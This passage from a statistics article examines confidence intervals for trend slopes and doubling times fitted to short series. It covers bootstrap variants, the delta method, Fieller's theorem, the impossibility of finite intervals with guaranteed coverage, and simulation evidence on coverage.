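The calibrated interval still had coverage below 90% in 31 of the 48 scenarios. In 27 of those, it had the highest coverage of all the methods, and in the other four its coverage averaged 88.7%. Its average length was 1.39, compared with 1.16 for the other methods, excluding two that performed poorly. Some of its advantage therefore comes from being about 20% longer, but length alone does not explain the result, because the longest of the remaining methods averaged 1.49.

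McCarthy and colleagues also tested the intervals on real data from 119,983 criminal offenses sentenced in a large US state between 2002 and 2007. They regressed the logarithm of the jail term on eight characteristics of the offense and offender, and treated the full-data coefficients as the truth. They then drew 10,000 random subsamples of 500 offenses and computed 90% intervals from each. Coverage mostly fell between 85% and 92%, and only the calibrated interval was consistently above 90%. The coefficient for days previously spent in jail was the hardest to cover, and the other methods averaged 87.0% on it. A straight line describes that relationship badly, which probably explains much of the shortfall.

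Rival methods still fell short with 500 observations, which suggests that a curved relationship can matter more than sample size. But the test provides little evidence about calibration with ten to twenty points, and even the simulations used at least 32. Two layers of pairs resampling can omit much of a short trend. With ten points, a second-level resample contains only 4.9 distinct points on average. In the twelve-date example, the isolated first model is missing from 35% of first-level resamples and 51% of second-level ones. For such data, calibrating with residual resampling seems safer if equal error variances are plausible, because it keeps all the dates.

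Using fewer inner resamples saves time but can make coverage less accurate. *Double-bootstrap methods that use a single double-bootstrap simulation* (2014) compared 90% intervals for means with 20 and 40 observations. A full inner layer gave more accurate coverage than a shortcut with one inner resample per outer resample, for both percentile and studentized intervals. Fitting a straight line to a dozen points is so fast that there is hardly any reason to use the shortcut.

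## The doubling time as the reciprocal of a slope

Readers of a growth trend usually want its doubling time, which is 365.25 days divided by the slope in doublings per year. Taking the reciprocal adds no new error, but it makes a symmetric error in the slope asymmetric in the doubling time. In the running example, the slope is 2.8 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.28, and the doubling time is 130 days. A slope two standard errors higher would give a doubling time of 109 days, which is 22 days shorter, and a slope two standard errors lower would give 163 days, which is 33 days longer.

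Other fields have the same problem. Physicists calculate a particle's momentum from the reciprocal of its track's curvature, an application listed in *Unbiased estimation in one-parameter exponential families* (2025). Astronomers calculate a star's distance from the reciprocal of its parallax, the small apparent shift in its position as the Earth orbits the Sun.

### How the skewness arises

Let β be the true slope, D the true doubling time and c the relative standard error. If the estimated slope is β(1 + cZ), where Z is a standard normal variable, the estimated doubling time is

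D̂ = D / (1 + cZ) = D(1 − cZ + c²Z² − …).

The term −cZ is symmetric and gives the estimated doubling time the same relative standard error as the slope estimate. The term c²Z² is never negative, so it lengthens the estimated doubling time whether the slope estimate is too high or too low.

Skewness is the average cubed deviation divided by the cube of the standard deviation. With these two terms, the deviation from the mean, as a fraction of D, is −cZ + c²(Z² − 1). In its cube, (−cZ)³ averages to zero, and the largest term that remains is 3c⁴Z²(Z² − 1). Since Z⁴ averages 3 and Z² averages 1, this term averages 3c⁴(3 − 1) = 6c⁴. The standard deviation is about c, so

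skewness ≈ 6c⁴/c³ = 6c.

To first order, the skewness of D̂ is six times the relative standard error c. In the running example it is 0.6, compared with 2 for an exponential distribution. The mean of D̂ is about D(1 + c²), which is only 1% too high in this example, so the asymmetry matters more than the bias.

### Inversion and the delta method

The simplest way to get an interval for the doubling time is to invert the ends of the slope's interval. If L and U are both positive, then

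L ≤ β ≤ U is the same statement as 365.25/U ≤ D ≤ 365.25/L.

The slope's t interval, 2.18 to 3.42, becomes 107 to 168 days. It extends 24 days below the estimate and 37 days above it.

The delta method, also called the Taylor series method, keeps only the symmetric term −cZ. The standard error of the doubling time is then 10% of 130 days, or 13 days, and the interval is 130 ± 2.228 × 13, or 101 to 160 days. This interval is nearly as long as the inverted interval but lies too low.

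Let T be the slope's error divided by its estimated standard error, as before, and t the t quantile. Rearranging the delta interval shows that it contains D when

|T| ≤ t · β/b̂.

Overestimating the slope makes the estimated doubling time too short and also shrinks the right-hand side, so a smaller error is enough for the interval to miss the true doubling time. With n = 12, normal errors and a true relative standard error of 10%, the true doubling time lies above the interval in about 4.3% of samples and below it in about 0.9%. The total is only slightly above 5%, so a test of total coverage would hardly detect the imbalance. The upper end of the interval, which marks the slowest growth compatible with the data, is too low.

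The difference is much larger when the trend is noisier. For example, seven points might give a slope of 4.1 doublings a year with a standard error of 1.2, a relative standard error of 29%. The t quantile for 5 degrees of freedom is 2.571, and the estimated doubling time is 89 days. The table also includes a delta interval calculated for the logarithm of the doubling time, and a basic interval, which reflects the percentiles around the estimate. Here the inverted t limits serve as those percentiles.

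| Method | n = 12, slope 2.8 ± 0.28 | n = 7, slope 4.1 ± 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted t interval | 107 to 168 days | 51 to 360 days |
| Delta method | 101 to 160 days | 22 to 156 days |
| Delta method on logarithms | 104 to 163 days | 42 to 189 days |
| Basic interval | 93 to 154 days | −182 to 127 days |

When converted back into slopes, the delta limits for n = 7 are far from symmetric around the estimated slope. The lower limit of 22 days corresponds to 16.6 doublings a year, more than ten standard errors above the estimate, while the upper limit of 156 days corresponds to 2.3 doublings a year, only 1.5 standard errors below it. If the true relative standard error is 29%, the true doubling time lies above the delta interval in 6% to 7% of samples and almost never below it. Computing the interval on the log scale helps, but it makes the interval symmetric in ratio, and the reciprocal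 of a noisy slope is more skewed than that.

### Which bootstrap intervals survive the reciprocal

If all the resampled slopes are positive, an analyst can find the percentiles of the slopes and invert them, or invert every slope and then find the percentiles, and will get exactly the same interval for the doubling time. This works because taking reciprocals reverses the order of the slopes, so the 250th smallest slope becomes the 250th largest doubling time.

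In the running example, the percentile interval for the slope is 2.30 to 3.30, and inverting its endpoints gives 111 to 159 days for the doubling time. The two intervals contain their true values in the same samples, so both have 89.6% coverage. Inversion corrects the shape of the interval but leaves it too narrow. Applying Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval to the resampled doubling times also corrects the width and gives 107 to 168 days, the same as inverting the t interval.

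Converting the endpoints of a BCa interval for the slope gives almost exactly the BCa interval for the doubling time. If 52% of resampled slopes fall below the estimated slope, 48% of resampled doubling times fall below the estimated doubling time, so the bias correction z₀ changes sign but keeps its size. The acceleration a also changes sign, but its size changes slightly because the delete-one formula uses differences between estimates, and taking reciprocals stretches some differences more than others. In the running example, with residuals of typical size, the size of a changes by only a few thousandths.

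Taking reciprocals of the ends of the slope's basic interval does not give the basic interval for the doubling time, because reflection preserves distances from the estimate, while the reciprocal stretches those on one side and compresses those on the other. In the running example, the basic and percentile intervals match for the slope, but for the doubling time the basic interval is 102 to 150 days and the percentile interval is 111 to 159. At n = 7, the basic interval for the doubling time is mostly negative because its lower end is twice the estimate minus the upper percentile, or 2 × 89 − 360 = −182 days. A negative doubling time would mean decline, which the slope's t interval, 1.02 to 7.18, excludes.

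Studentizing the doubling time directly also changes the result. For a resample with slope b*, the delta standard error is 365.25 · SE*/b*², so the studentized error is

(D* − D̂) / SE(D*) = −t* · b*/b̂,

where t* is the studentized error of the slope. A resample with a slope near zero has a very long doubling time, but its standard error is larger still, so its studentized error is close to zero. The resamples that should extend the interval upwards therefore contribute little to it. In the seven-point example with normal errors, the upper end would be below 200 days instead of 360. A better procedure is to studentize the slope and invert the limits, which keeps the coverage of the slope's studentized interval.

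### When the slope may be zero

Suppose the standard error in the seven-point trend is 1.7 instead of 1.2. The t interval for the slope is then −0.27 to 8.47 doublings a year, so the data are compatible with fast growth, no growth and slow decline. Inverting this interval takes some care:

- Slopes from 0 to 8.47 correspond to doubling times of 43 days or more, with no upper limit.
- A slope of exactly zero means that the quantity never doubles.
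- Slopes from −0.27 to 0 correspond to halving times of 1,353 days or more.

Inverting the two endpoints gives −1,353 and 43 days, and the correct set of doubling times is everything outside the range between them. Reporting "−1,353 to 43 days" would give the values that the data exclude, such as a doubling time of one day.

The t interval includes zero whenever the relative standard error exceeds 1/t, which is 45% at n = 12 and 39% at n = 7. If the true slope is 4.1 and the true standard error is 1.2, this would happen by chance in about 22% of repeated seven-point histories.

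Sorting resampled doubling times produces the same mistake. With a standard error of 1.7, residual resampling gives slopes with a standard deviation of 1.44. If these slopes are roughly normal, about 22 in 10,000 are negative. Two almost equal slopes on either side of zero have doubling times at opposite ends of the sorted list, because the slope just below zero gives a huge negative doubling time and the one just above gives a huge positive one.

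The expanded percentile interval for seven points cuts off 0.12% at each end, or about 12 of the 10,000 values. For the sorted doubling times, this gives an interval from about −1,050 to 1,800 days. That interval includes a doubling time of one day, although no resample gives a value near that, and it excludes the possibility of no growth. For the slopes, the same percentiles give an interval from −0.27 to 8.47, which includes a slope of zero, or no growth.

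The ordinary percentile interval excludes zero only because it is too narrow. It runs from 1.28 to 6.92 doublings a year, which gives a plausible doubling time of 53 to 284 days. Discarding the resamples with negative slopes also gives a plausible interval, but this removes the evidence that growth may have stopped. It is safer to sort all the slopes and invert the interval's limits only if both are positive.

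Sometimes the data cannot determine the reciprocal. R-bloggers' *the curious incident of the inverse of the mean* (2016) considers a single normal observation whose mean is the reciprocal of an unknown positive quantity. If the observation is small or negative, the unknown quantity must be large, but very different large values fit it about equally well. A nearly flat trend likewise shows that the doubling time is long, but not whether it is five years or fifty.

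### Why averages of doubling times mislead

The reciprocal of a normal variable has no mean. Suppose that the estimated slope has probability density f(0) at zero, which is positive for any normal distribution, however small it may be. For a large number of days M,

P(D̂ > M) = P(0 < b̂ < 365.25/M) ≈ 365.25 · f(0)/M.

The average of a positive quantity is the area under the curve of P(D̂ > M), plotted against M. When the curve is proportional to 1/M, the area between 1,000 and 2,000 days equals the area between 2,000 and 4,000, and each further doubling adds the same amount, so the total is infinite. Slopes just below zero contribute an infinite negative amount, and the two infinities don't cancel to any definite value, so D̂ has neither a mean nor a variance. von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, make the same point about the ratio of two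 estimated means. Zaman (1981), in *Estimators Without Moments*, found that whether such an estimator is acceptable depends heavily on how one measures the loss from an error.

This is consistent with the earlier formulas for the average and the skewness, which describe the bulk of the distribution and ignore slopes near zero. Ignoring those slopes is reasonable when zero is ten standard errors away, as in the running example, because normal resamples would almost never get near it.

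In a noisy trend, some resampled slopes fall close to zero. When the standard error is 1.7, about one resample in 10,000 has a slope within 0.01 of zero, which gives a doubling time of at least 36,525 days in absolute value. A single such value shifts the average of 10,000 doubling times by at least 3.7 days and makes their standard deviation at least about 365 days. Another run without such a resample would give a very different standard deviation. Drawing more resamples does not help, because it also produces more extreme values. An interval of the estimate plus or minus two bootstrap standard deviations is therefore meaningless for such a doubling time. The median is stable, and so are the percentiles if the slopes are clearly positive.

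Pairs resampling can cause problems even when the trend is estimated more precisely. In the twelve-date example with few early models, 3% of resamples omit the first three points, which multiplies the standard error of the slope by 3.4. In those resamples, a relative standard error of 10% becomes 34%, so the slope is only about three standard errors from zero.

Averaging doubling times from separate trends has a related problem. Two trends with slopes of 2 and 4 doublings per year have doubling times of 183 and 91 days, which average 137 days. Their average slope of 3 gives a doubling time of 122 days. If the slower trend is almost flat, its doubling time dominates the average.

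Mehrara, Forssell-Aronsson and colleagues compared the doubling time of tumors with their specific growth rate, the slope on a natural logarithmic scale, in *Quantitative analysis of tumor growth rate and changes in tumor marker level*. They concluded that doubling times give incorrect estimates of average growth when the growth rates are very uncertain, and that the growth rate itself is less affected. For a trend fit, this is a reason to do all averaging and resampling with slopes and convert only the final result to a doubling time.

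### Fieller's theorem

Inverting the slope's t interval is a special case of a method that E. C. Fieller developed between the 1930s and 1950s for the ratio of two uncertain quantities. Let the ratio be ρ = μ₂/μ₁. At the true ρ, the difference μ₂ − ρμ₁ is zero, so one can test any candidate value of ρ by checking whether the estimated difference is too far from zero:

T(ρ) = (μ̂₂ − ρμ̂₁) / √(v₂₂ − 2ρv₁₂ + ρ²v₁₁).

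Here v₁₁ and v₂₂ are the estimated variances of μ̂₁ and μ̂₂, and v₁₂ is their estimated covariance. With normal data, T(ρ) at the true ratio follows a t distribution, whatever that ratio is. Fieller's set contains every ρ for which |T(ρ)| is at most the t quantile, so its coverage is exact.

For a doubling time, the numerator is the constant 365.25, so v₂₂ and v₁₂ are zero. This leaves

T(D) = (365.25 − D·b̂) / (|D|·SE),

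which is (365.25/D − b̂)/SE, apart from its sign when D is negative. A doubling time thus belongs to Fieller's set when the corresponding slope belongs to the t interval.

Von Luxburg and Franz explain the possible shapes of the confidence set with a picture. They plot the denominator horizontally and the numerator vertically, so a ratio is the slope of a line through the origin. An ellipse around the estimate shows its uncertainty, and the set contains every ratio whose line touches the ellipse. If the ellipse does not touch the vertical axis, the set is an ordinary interval. If it crosses the axis but does not contain the origin, the set is unbounded in both directions with a gap in the middle. If it contains the origin, the set is the whole real line.

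The confidence set for a doubling time can take only two of these shapes, because the numerator is known. The ellipse shrinks to a horizontal segment at height 365.25, which never touches the origin, so the confidence set always excludes some very short doubling times.

The date on which a trend will reach some level is a ratio with an estimated numerator, so its interval requires Fieller's full formula. In the running example, the fitted line will be five doublings above its average height an estimated 5/2.8 = 1.79 years after the average date. Inverting the t interval for the slope gives 1.46 to 2.30 years, but this leaves out the average height's standard error of 0.24 doublings. Fieller's formula includes it and gives 1.42 to 2.34 years.

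Many practitioners avoid Fieller's method because its confidence sets can look strange, but Lye and Hirschberg, in *Ratios of Parameters*, recommend it over the delta method for ratios of econometric estimates. Hwang (1995), in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, reported low coverage for existing resampling intervals and proposed a bootstrap version of Fieller's method that resamples T instead of the ratio, then solves for ρ. For a doubling time, this means studentizing the slope and inverting the limits.

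Von Luxburg and Franz compared Hwang's method with Fieller's in simulations with samples as small as 20 and a target coverage of 90%. With normal data, Fieller's coverage was slightly above the target and Hwang's slightly below it. The results were similar when one variable had an exponential distribution, which is moderately skewed. Both methods can fail when the data have tails so heavy that their variance is infinite.

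### Why an always-finite interval cannot guarantee coverage

No better method can remove the possibility of an infinitely long interval. In *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved that, for a certain class of problems, no confidence interval has both a positive guaranteed coverage and a finite expected length. The class includes inverse regression, such as estimating the date at which a line reaches a given level. Guaranteed coverage is the lowest coverage over all possible true values, as in Neyman's definition.

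The same is true of doubling times if two conditions hold. First, the true slope can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the doubling time has no upper limit. Second, the distribution of the data changes smoothly with the slope, so a very slow trend produces almost the same data as a flat one. Normal errors with a fixed variance satisfy the second condition.

A method that always gives a finite upper end for the doubling time has a guaranteed coverage of zero, whatever its nominal level. Suppose such a method is applied to data from a flat trend. There is some number of days, M, that the upper end exceeds in only 1% of samples. Now suppose the true slope is positive but so small that the data look almost the same and the doubling time is longer than M. The upper end still exceeds M in only about 1% of samples, so the interval contains the true doubling time in at most about 1% of them. The same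 argument works for any smaller percentage.

*Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) extended the result and applied it to ratios of regression coefficients. A valid 95% confidence set for such a ratio must be unbounded in at least 95% of samples when both coefficients are zero, and in some samples for all other coefficient values. Dufour notes that bootstrap intervals that are always finite therefore cannot be valid either. His version assumes that the numerator is also estimated, but the argument above needs only a slope that can approach zero.

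A larger sample does not restore the coverage guarantee. Hwang and Liu (1992) stress in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions* that the minimum coverage in models of this class stays at zero for any fixed sample size. With more data, the slopes where coverage is low are closer to zero, but they still exist.

How much this matters depends on the ratio of the true slope to its standard error. If the standard error is known and the errors are normal, a nominal 95% delta interval for the doubling time has about 95% coverage when the slope is ten standard errors from zero, 81% when it is one standard error from zero, and 34% when it is a tenth of a standard error from zero. The theorem is therefore no reason to distrust an inverted interval for a trend as clear as the one in the running example, whose slope interval is far from zero.

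Reporting the interval only when it is finite does not solve the problem, as Tsao (1998) showed for Fieller's sets. The t interval for the slope gives a finite interval for the doubling time only when it excludes zero. If the true slope is almost zero, a t interval that excludes zero usually excludes the true slope too, so coverage among the finite intervals can be close to zero.

An additional assumption can make the interval finite. If the analyst assumes growth of at least 0.5 doublings a year, the doubling time cannot exceed 730 days, and the unbounded set in the seven-point example becomes 43 to 730 days. But the upper limit then comes from the assumption instead of the data. Ruling out only a slope of exactly zero would leave the set unbounded, because slopes close to zero give arbitrarily long doubling times.

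### Evidence from regressions with 13 and 15 points

Economists have tested several of these methods on real data sets about as small as a typical AI trend. In *Confidence Intervals for Elasticities and Flexibilities*, Dorfman, Kling and Sexton (1990) used annual US data on six foods, with 13 observations for tomatoes and 15 for each of the others. They regressed each food's price on its quantity and on income to estimate price and income flexibilities. A price flexibility is the percentage change in price that goes with a 1% change in quantity, and an income flexibility is the percentage change in price that goes with a 1% change in income. Each is a regression coefficient multiplied by the average quantity or income and divided by the average price, so it is a ratio of two estimates.

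They treated each fitted equation as the truth and generated 500 artificial data sets from it by resampling residuals, which they first rescaled because fitting shrinks them. For each data set, they calculated 90% intervals, using another 500 resamples for the bootstrap methods. The table shows coverage averaged over the six foods.

| Method | Price flexibilities | Income flexibilities |
|---|---|---|
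| Fieller | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Delta method | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| Percentile | 88.2% | 93.9% |
| Bias-corrected | 88.4% | 93.9% |
| BCa | 88.1% | 93.9% |
| Scheffé | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The simulation error for a single food is about 1.3 percentage points. Coverage differed significantly from 90% in 2 of the 12 cases each for Fieller's method and the delta method, in 8 for the percentile interval and in 7 for BCa. Coverage was worst for the price of beef, at about 85% for all three bootstrap methods. Scheffé's method, a modification of Fieller's that avoids unbounded sets, gave intervals too wide to be useful. For the price of potatoes, its average interval was −5.26 to −0.03, compared with −4.07 to −1.17 for Fieller's.

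The price results fit the theory of the percentile interval. Since the residuals were rescaled, the remaining fault should be that the interval uses a normal quantile instead of a t quantile. With 15 points and three coefficients, this makes the interval 8% too short and gives coverage of about 87%. For potatoes, the average percentile interval was 7% shorter than Fieller's. BCa did no better, as expected for estimates with little skewness.

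For income, the bootstrap intervals were again shorter than Fieller's, yet they contained the true value more often. A shorter interval around nearly the same center should normally contain it less often, and Dorfman and colleagues don't explain why the opposite happened. The price results therefore seem the better guide to the effect of small samples.

The good performance of the delta method probably does not carry over to doubling times. Miller, Capps and Wells (1984) pointed out in *Confidence Intervals for Elasticities and Flexibilities from Linear Equations* that exact intervals for flexibilities are not symmetric around the estimate. But in 10 of the 12 cases, the ratio met published conditions for being close to normal, including a relative standard error of at most 9% in the denominator and more than 19% in the coefficient in the numerator. Most of the uncertainty was therefore in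 the numerator, where it causes no skewness, whereas all the uncertainty in a doubling time is in the denominator. Dorfman and colleagues also reported only total coverage, which would not reveal one-sided errors that cancel.

A later study, published in 1998 by David Letson and B. D. McCullough and summarized by Zrimšek and Štrumbelj, suggests that calibrating with the double bootstrap can improve on the percentile interval for such ratios. The double bootstrap performed better in simulations that also used 13 and 15 observations, 500 data sets and a 90% target.

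## Coverage found in simulation studies

Most simulation studies of bootstrap intervals have looked at means. Few have looked at slopes, and even fewer at slopes fitted to ten to twenty points. The studies also differ in precision. In a simulation of 1,000 samples, the estimated coverage of an interval with a true coverage of 95% can range from about 93.6% to 96.4% by chance. With 10,000 samples, the range is 94.6% to 95.4%. Estimating one-sided miss rates takes even larger simulations, because with 1,000 samples a true rate of 2.5% can easily come out as 1.5% or 3.5%.

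### Means of normal and exponential data

Hesterberg avoided this problem by using the fact that, in normal data, the sample mean is independent of the deviations from it. For each simulated set of deviations, he calculated exactly how often the interval would miss the true mean, instead of drawing one sample mean and recording a hit or a miss. A similar method works for exponential data. His 10,000 samples per setting, each with 10,000 resamples, gave estimates at least as precise as 89,000 ordinary samples would.

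For normal data, the t and studentized intervals did very well even in the smallest samples, while the percentile and basic intervals missed the true value far too often in small samples. Hesterberg attributes these misses to the two causes of narrowness described earlier and to the way the intervals respond to skewness. A small normal sample usually looks a little skewed by chance, and adjusting for this makes an interval's endpoints less stable. The expanded percentile interval did much better, but this instability still made it poor at n = 5.

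For exponential data, every interval was too short on the right, so it fell below the true mean too often. Most also fell above it too rarely. The table shows how many observations each interval needs before both one-sided miss rates are within 10% of the 2.5% target (2.25% to 2.75%).

| Interval for the mean of exponential data | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Studentized | 101 |
| t interval with skewness correction | 220 |
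| Expanded percentile | 2,235 |
| Percentile | 2,383 |
| t interval | 4,815 |
| t interval with bootstrap standard error | 5,063 |
| Basic | more than 8,000 |

The runner-up needs no resampling. With κ equal to the sample skewness divided by 6√n, its ends are

x̄ + (s/√n) · [κ(1 + 2t²) ± t].

For 20 values with a skewness of 2, κ is 0.075 and t is 2.093, so the interval extends 1.4 standard errors below the mean and 2.8 above it. In practice the correction is usually smaller, because skewness estimated from a small sample tends to be too low.

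At n = 100, the t interval lies below the true mean in about 4.2% of samples and above it in 0.8%, according to Hesterberg's large-sample formulas. The same formulas give 3.6% and 1.4% for the percentile interval. Both pairs add up to 5%, so a study that counted only total misses would not detect the imbalance in either interval.

### A broad comparison of methods

Zrimšek and Štrumbelj ran the widest comparison. They simulated 10,000 samples for each combination of seven sample sizes from 4 to 256, seven distributions, six statistics and six confidence levels. The statistics were the mean, median, standard deviation, correlation, and 5th and 95th percentiles. They used 1,000 resamples per interval and report that 100 would have led to the same conclusions, while 10 made the results noticeably worse.

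They argue that the seriousness of a coverage error depends on the nominal level. An interval with 51% coverage instead of 50% is nearly right, but one with 96% instead of 95% misses a fifth less often than it should. They therefore score each method by the information a reader loses by trusting the nominal level. By their lenient standard, a 95% interval passes if its coverage is between about 92.4% and 97.3%. The table gives the share of two-sided 90% and 95% intervals that failed.

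| Method | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | Means only, all n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double bootstrap | 50% | 58% | 52% | 25% |
| BCa | 89% | 69% | 63% | 46% |
| Percentile | 78% | 77% | 63% | 49% |
| Estimate ± normal quantile × bootstrap standard error | 81% | 76% | 56% | 48% |
| Studentized | 72% | 81% | 76% | 17% |
| Basic | 100% | 94% | 85% | 49% |

At n = 16, every method failed more often than it passed. The failure rates are high partly because the set includes hard problems, such as the 95th percentile of lognormal data. The studentized interval did poorly overall but best for means. It needs a standard error for each resample, which Zrimšek and Štrumbelj estimated by resampling a second time. That estimate is often inaccurate for medians and extreme percentiles.

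The double bootstrap had no clear advantage over textbook methods for small samples. For the mean at n = 8, the t interval was clearly better in 4 of 36 combinations, and the double bootstrap was clearly better than a textbook method in another 4. At n = 16, the counts were 8 for the t interval and 13 for the double bootstrap. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj acknowledge that with 4 or 8 observations, a method that assumes a distribution is often better than the bootstrap, even when the assumption is false.

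They also summarize 35 earlier simulation studies, published between 1981 and 2023. Two of these concern means in samples close to the size of a trend fit. In 1993, R. Stanny simulated normal and exponential samples of 5 to 25 observations. The double bootstrap was at least as good as the usual interval, except at n = 5, and the percentile interval was the worst. In 2005, Zhou and Dinh found that the studentized interval was better than BCa for lognormal and gamma samples of 10 to 50 observations.

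According to the summary, a textbook method beat the best bootstrap method in only three studies, not counting an early one in which the best bootstrap method was the percentile interval. One of the three is Puth and colleagues' simulation of correlations in normal data, where the textbook interval had close to 95% coverage and BCa had 93% to 94% at n = 10 and n = 20. This count makes the bootstrap look better than it would in practice, because an analyst has to choose a method before knowing which will perform best. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) reports that the bootstrap intervals it tested performed worse than classical ones at small n.

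Only four of the 35 studies concern regression. Two of them used at least 50 observations, and the other two, the studies of economic ratios, used 13 and 15. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj left regression coefficients out of their own simulations.

### How far results for means apply to slopes

Hesterberg lists the sources of error in a confidence interval for a mean and how fast each error shrinks as n grows. For each source, the table also shows what happens with a slope when the dates are evenly spaced and the analyst resamples residuals.

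| Source of error | Size | t interval | Percentile | Studentized | Slope with evenly spaced dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness | 1/√n | affected | partly | no | cancels |
| Residuals too small | 1/n | no | affected | no | larger, because the line has two coefficients |
| Random standard error | 1/n | partly | affected | no | remains |
| Randomly estimated skewness | 1/n^(3/2) | no | affected | no | cancels |

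The results for normal means therefore also apply to such slopes, although the intervals are slightly narrower. The results for exponential means mostly do not apply, because the skewness that causes them cancels between early and late points. A large-sample approximation suggests that exponential errors would change the t interval's total coverage by only about half a percentage point at n = 12.

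Uneven dates bring some of the skewness back. If the errors have skewness γ and the dates have skewness γₓ, the one-sided miss rates of a 95% t interval are, to leading order,

- for a mean, 2.5% ± 8.5% · γ/√n
- for a slope, 2.5% ± 2.8% · γγₓ/√n.

The coefficient for a slope is smaller because the slope's standard error is uncorrelated with the slope, whereas the standard error of a skewed mean rises and falls with the mean. In the twelve-date example with a few early models, the skewness of the dates, γₓ, is −1.23. With exponential errors, which have a skewness of 2, the true slope would lie above the interval in about 4.5% of samples and below it in about 0.5%, because an occasional early model far above the trend lowers the fitted slope. Bringing both rates within 10% of their target would take about 740 points with dates this skewed, compared with nearly 5,000 for a mean.

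### Slopes with ten to twenty points

Hall and Mayo (2008), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals and Coverage Probabilities of Regression Parameter Estimates*, tested BCa intervals for slopes at n = 10. (Matthew Hall is not the Hall who proved the theorems on slopes.) They drew the x values from a normal distribution and the errors from five distributions: normal, Laplace, Cauchy, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, and a normal distribution in which a tenth of the errors are much larger. They generated 1,000 samples for each setting and resampled whole (x, y) points for the bootstrap.

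Their main interest was an estimator that resists outliers. Any two points determine a line, so ten points give 45 slopes. The least-squares slope is a weighted average of them,

b̂ = Σ(xⱼ − xᵢ)² bᵢⱼ / Σ(xⱼ − xᵢ)²,

where bᵢⱼ is the slope through points i and j and the sums run over all pairs. Pairs that are far apart in time count most. Hall and Mayo discarded the lines that fitted the full data worst and averaged the rest. They also tried least absolute deviations, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals.

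With 1,000 resamples, coverage ranged from 90% to 98% across all estimators and distributions. Least squares had the lowest coverage, generally below 95%. Discarding a quarter or half of the lines gave coverage of about 95%, while least absolute deviations and heavier trimming gave higher coverage.

With normal errors, the extra coverage came with a wider range of interval ends. The range from the lowest 2.5% of lower ends to the highest 2.5% of upper ends was about 4.2 for least squares, 5.0 with half the lines discarded and 6.0 for least absolute deviations. With Laplace errors, which have longer tails, discarding half the lines gave a shorter range than least squares.

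The next table sets these results beside the earlier calculation for normal errors and the study of food prices.

| Setting | n | Target | Classical interval | Percentile | BCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation: normal errors, even dates, residual resampling | 10 | 95% | 95% (t) | 88% | about 88% |
| Calculation: as above | 15 | 95% | 95% (t) | 91% | about 91% |
| Hall and Mayo: five error distributions, pairs resampling | 10 | 95% | – | – | at least 90%, generally below 95% |
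| Price flexibilities: residual resampling, rescaled residuals | 13 and 15 | 90% | 91% (Fieller) | 88% | 88% |

BCa did somewhat better in Hall and Mayo's simulations than the calculation predicts. Pairs resampling is a likely reason, since letting the dates vary widens the bootstrap distribution.

None of these studies measured the studentized interval. McCarthy and colleagues included it in their simulations of slopes, but their smallest samples had 32 points. The interval's good reputation for short trends therefore depends on Hall's theorem and on simulations of means. Wilcox's simulations of slopes show that methods that work in simpler settings can be inaccurate when random dates, unequal variances and long tails occur together. Only his widened percentile interval was reasonably accurate throughout.

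### Unequal variances

The University of Virginia Library's *Bootstrapping Residuals for Linear Models with Heteroskedastic Errors Invites Trouble* warns against residual resampling when the error variance is unequal. Its simulation compares the coverage of 95% percentile intervals from residual and pairs resampling at several levels of heteroskedasticity.

The effect of unequal noise on coverage depends on which measurements are noisier. In the twelve-date example, doubling the noise in the isolated first measurement makes the textbook standard error 31% too low. By a rough calculation, coverage then falls to about 85% for the t interval and about 76% for the percentile interval from residual resampling. If the last six measurements are the noisy ones instead, the standard error is 19% too high, and coverage rises to about 98% for the t interval and 94% for the percentile interval. The percentile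 interval is nearly right in that case because two errors cancel. A simulation in which noise grows with x can therefore find different coverage from one in which the noise is at an isolated point.

### Errors that persist over time

Climate researchers have studied correlated errors more than most, because a warm year tends to follow a warm year. In *Trend analysis of climate time series*, Mudelsee (2019) fitted a straight line to 138 years of global temperatures and estimated that deviations from it persist for about four years. If the correlation decays exponentially at that rate, neighboring years have a correlation of e^(−1/4) = 0.78. In a long record, this makes the true standard error of the slope nearly three times the value calculated by assuming independent errors. Mudelsee recommends block resampling instead of the ordinary bootstrap, which destroys the correlation, and recommends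 checking an interval's coverage by simulation with artificial data.

His example also shows that persistence is hard to distinguish from a poor choice of curve. Because warming has accelerated, the temperature residuals still contain a long-term trend, which inflates the estimated persistence. In a short record, a gentle bend and correlated errors can look the same.

The table gives approximate coverage for n = 12 with evenly spaced dates and normal errors whose correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each time step between them. The calculation scales the t distribution by the ratio in the second column but ignores the further loss of degrees of freedom, so the figures for strong positive correlation are probably too high.

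| Correlation between neighboring errors | True standard error divided by typical textbook one | t interval | Percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.69 | 99% | 97% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 1.49 | 83% | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.91 | 73% | 63% |

Even a correlation of 0.2, which is impossible to detect reliably with twelve points, reduces the t interval's coverage as much as switching to the percentile interval would with independent errors. The same correlation reduces the percentile interval's coverage more, because that interval is already too short when errors are independent.

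The simulations in *To be or not to be valid in testing* agree with the pattern for negative correlation. The classical t test of a slope remained valid when x was a fixed trend and the errors were mainly negatively correlated. With such data, an alternative test that uses differences between neighboring points lacked power, and another method that estimates the correlation along with the line failed to converge in small samples.

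Block resampling can recover only part of the lost coverage at this sample size. With blocks of three points, each resample preserves two thirds of the neighboring pairs and one third of the pairs two steps apart. When the correlation is 0.4, the resamples capture a little over half of the extra variance, so the percentile interval's coverage would rise from 74% to about 82% at best. The actual gain would be smaller because the fitted line absorbs some of the correlation in the errors, leaving less in the residuals.

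### Scores of AI models

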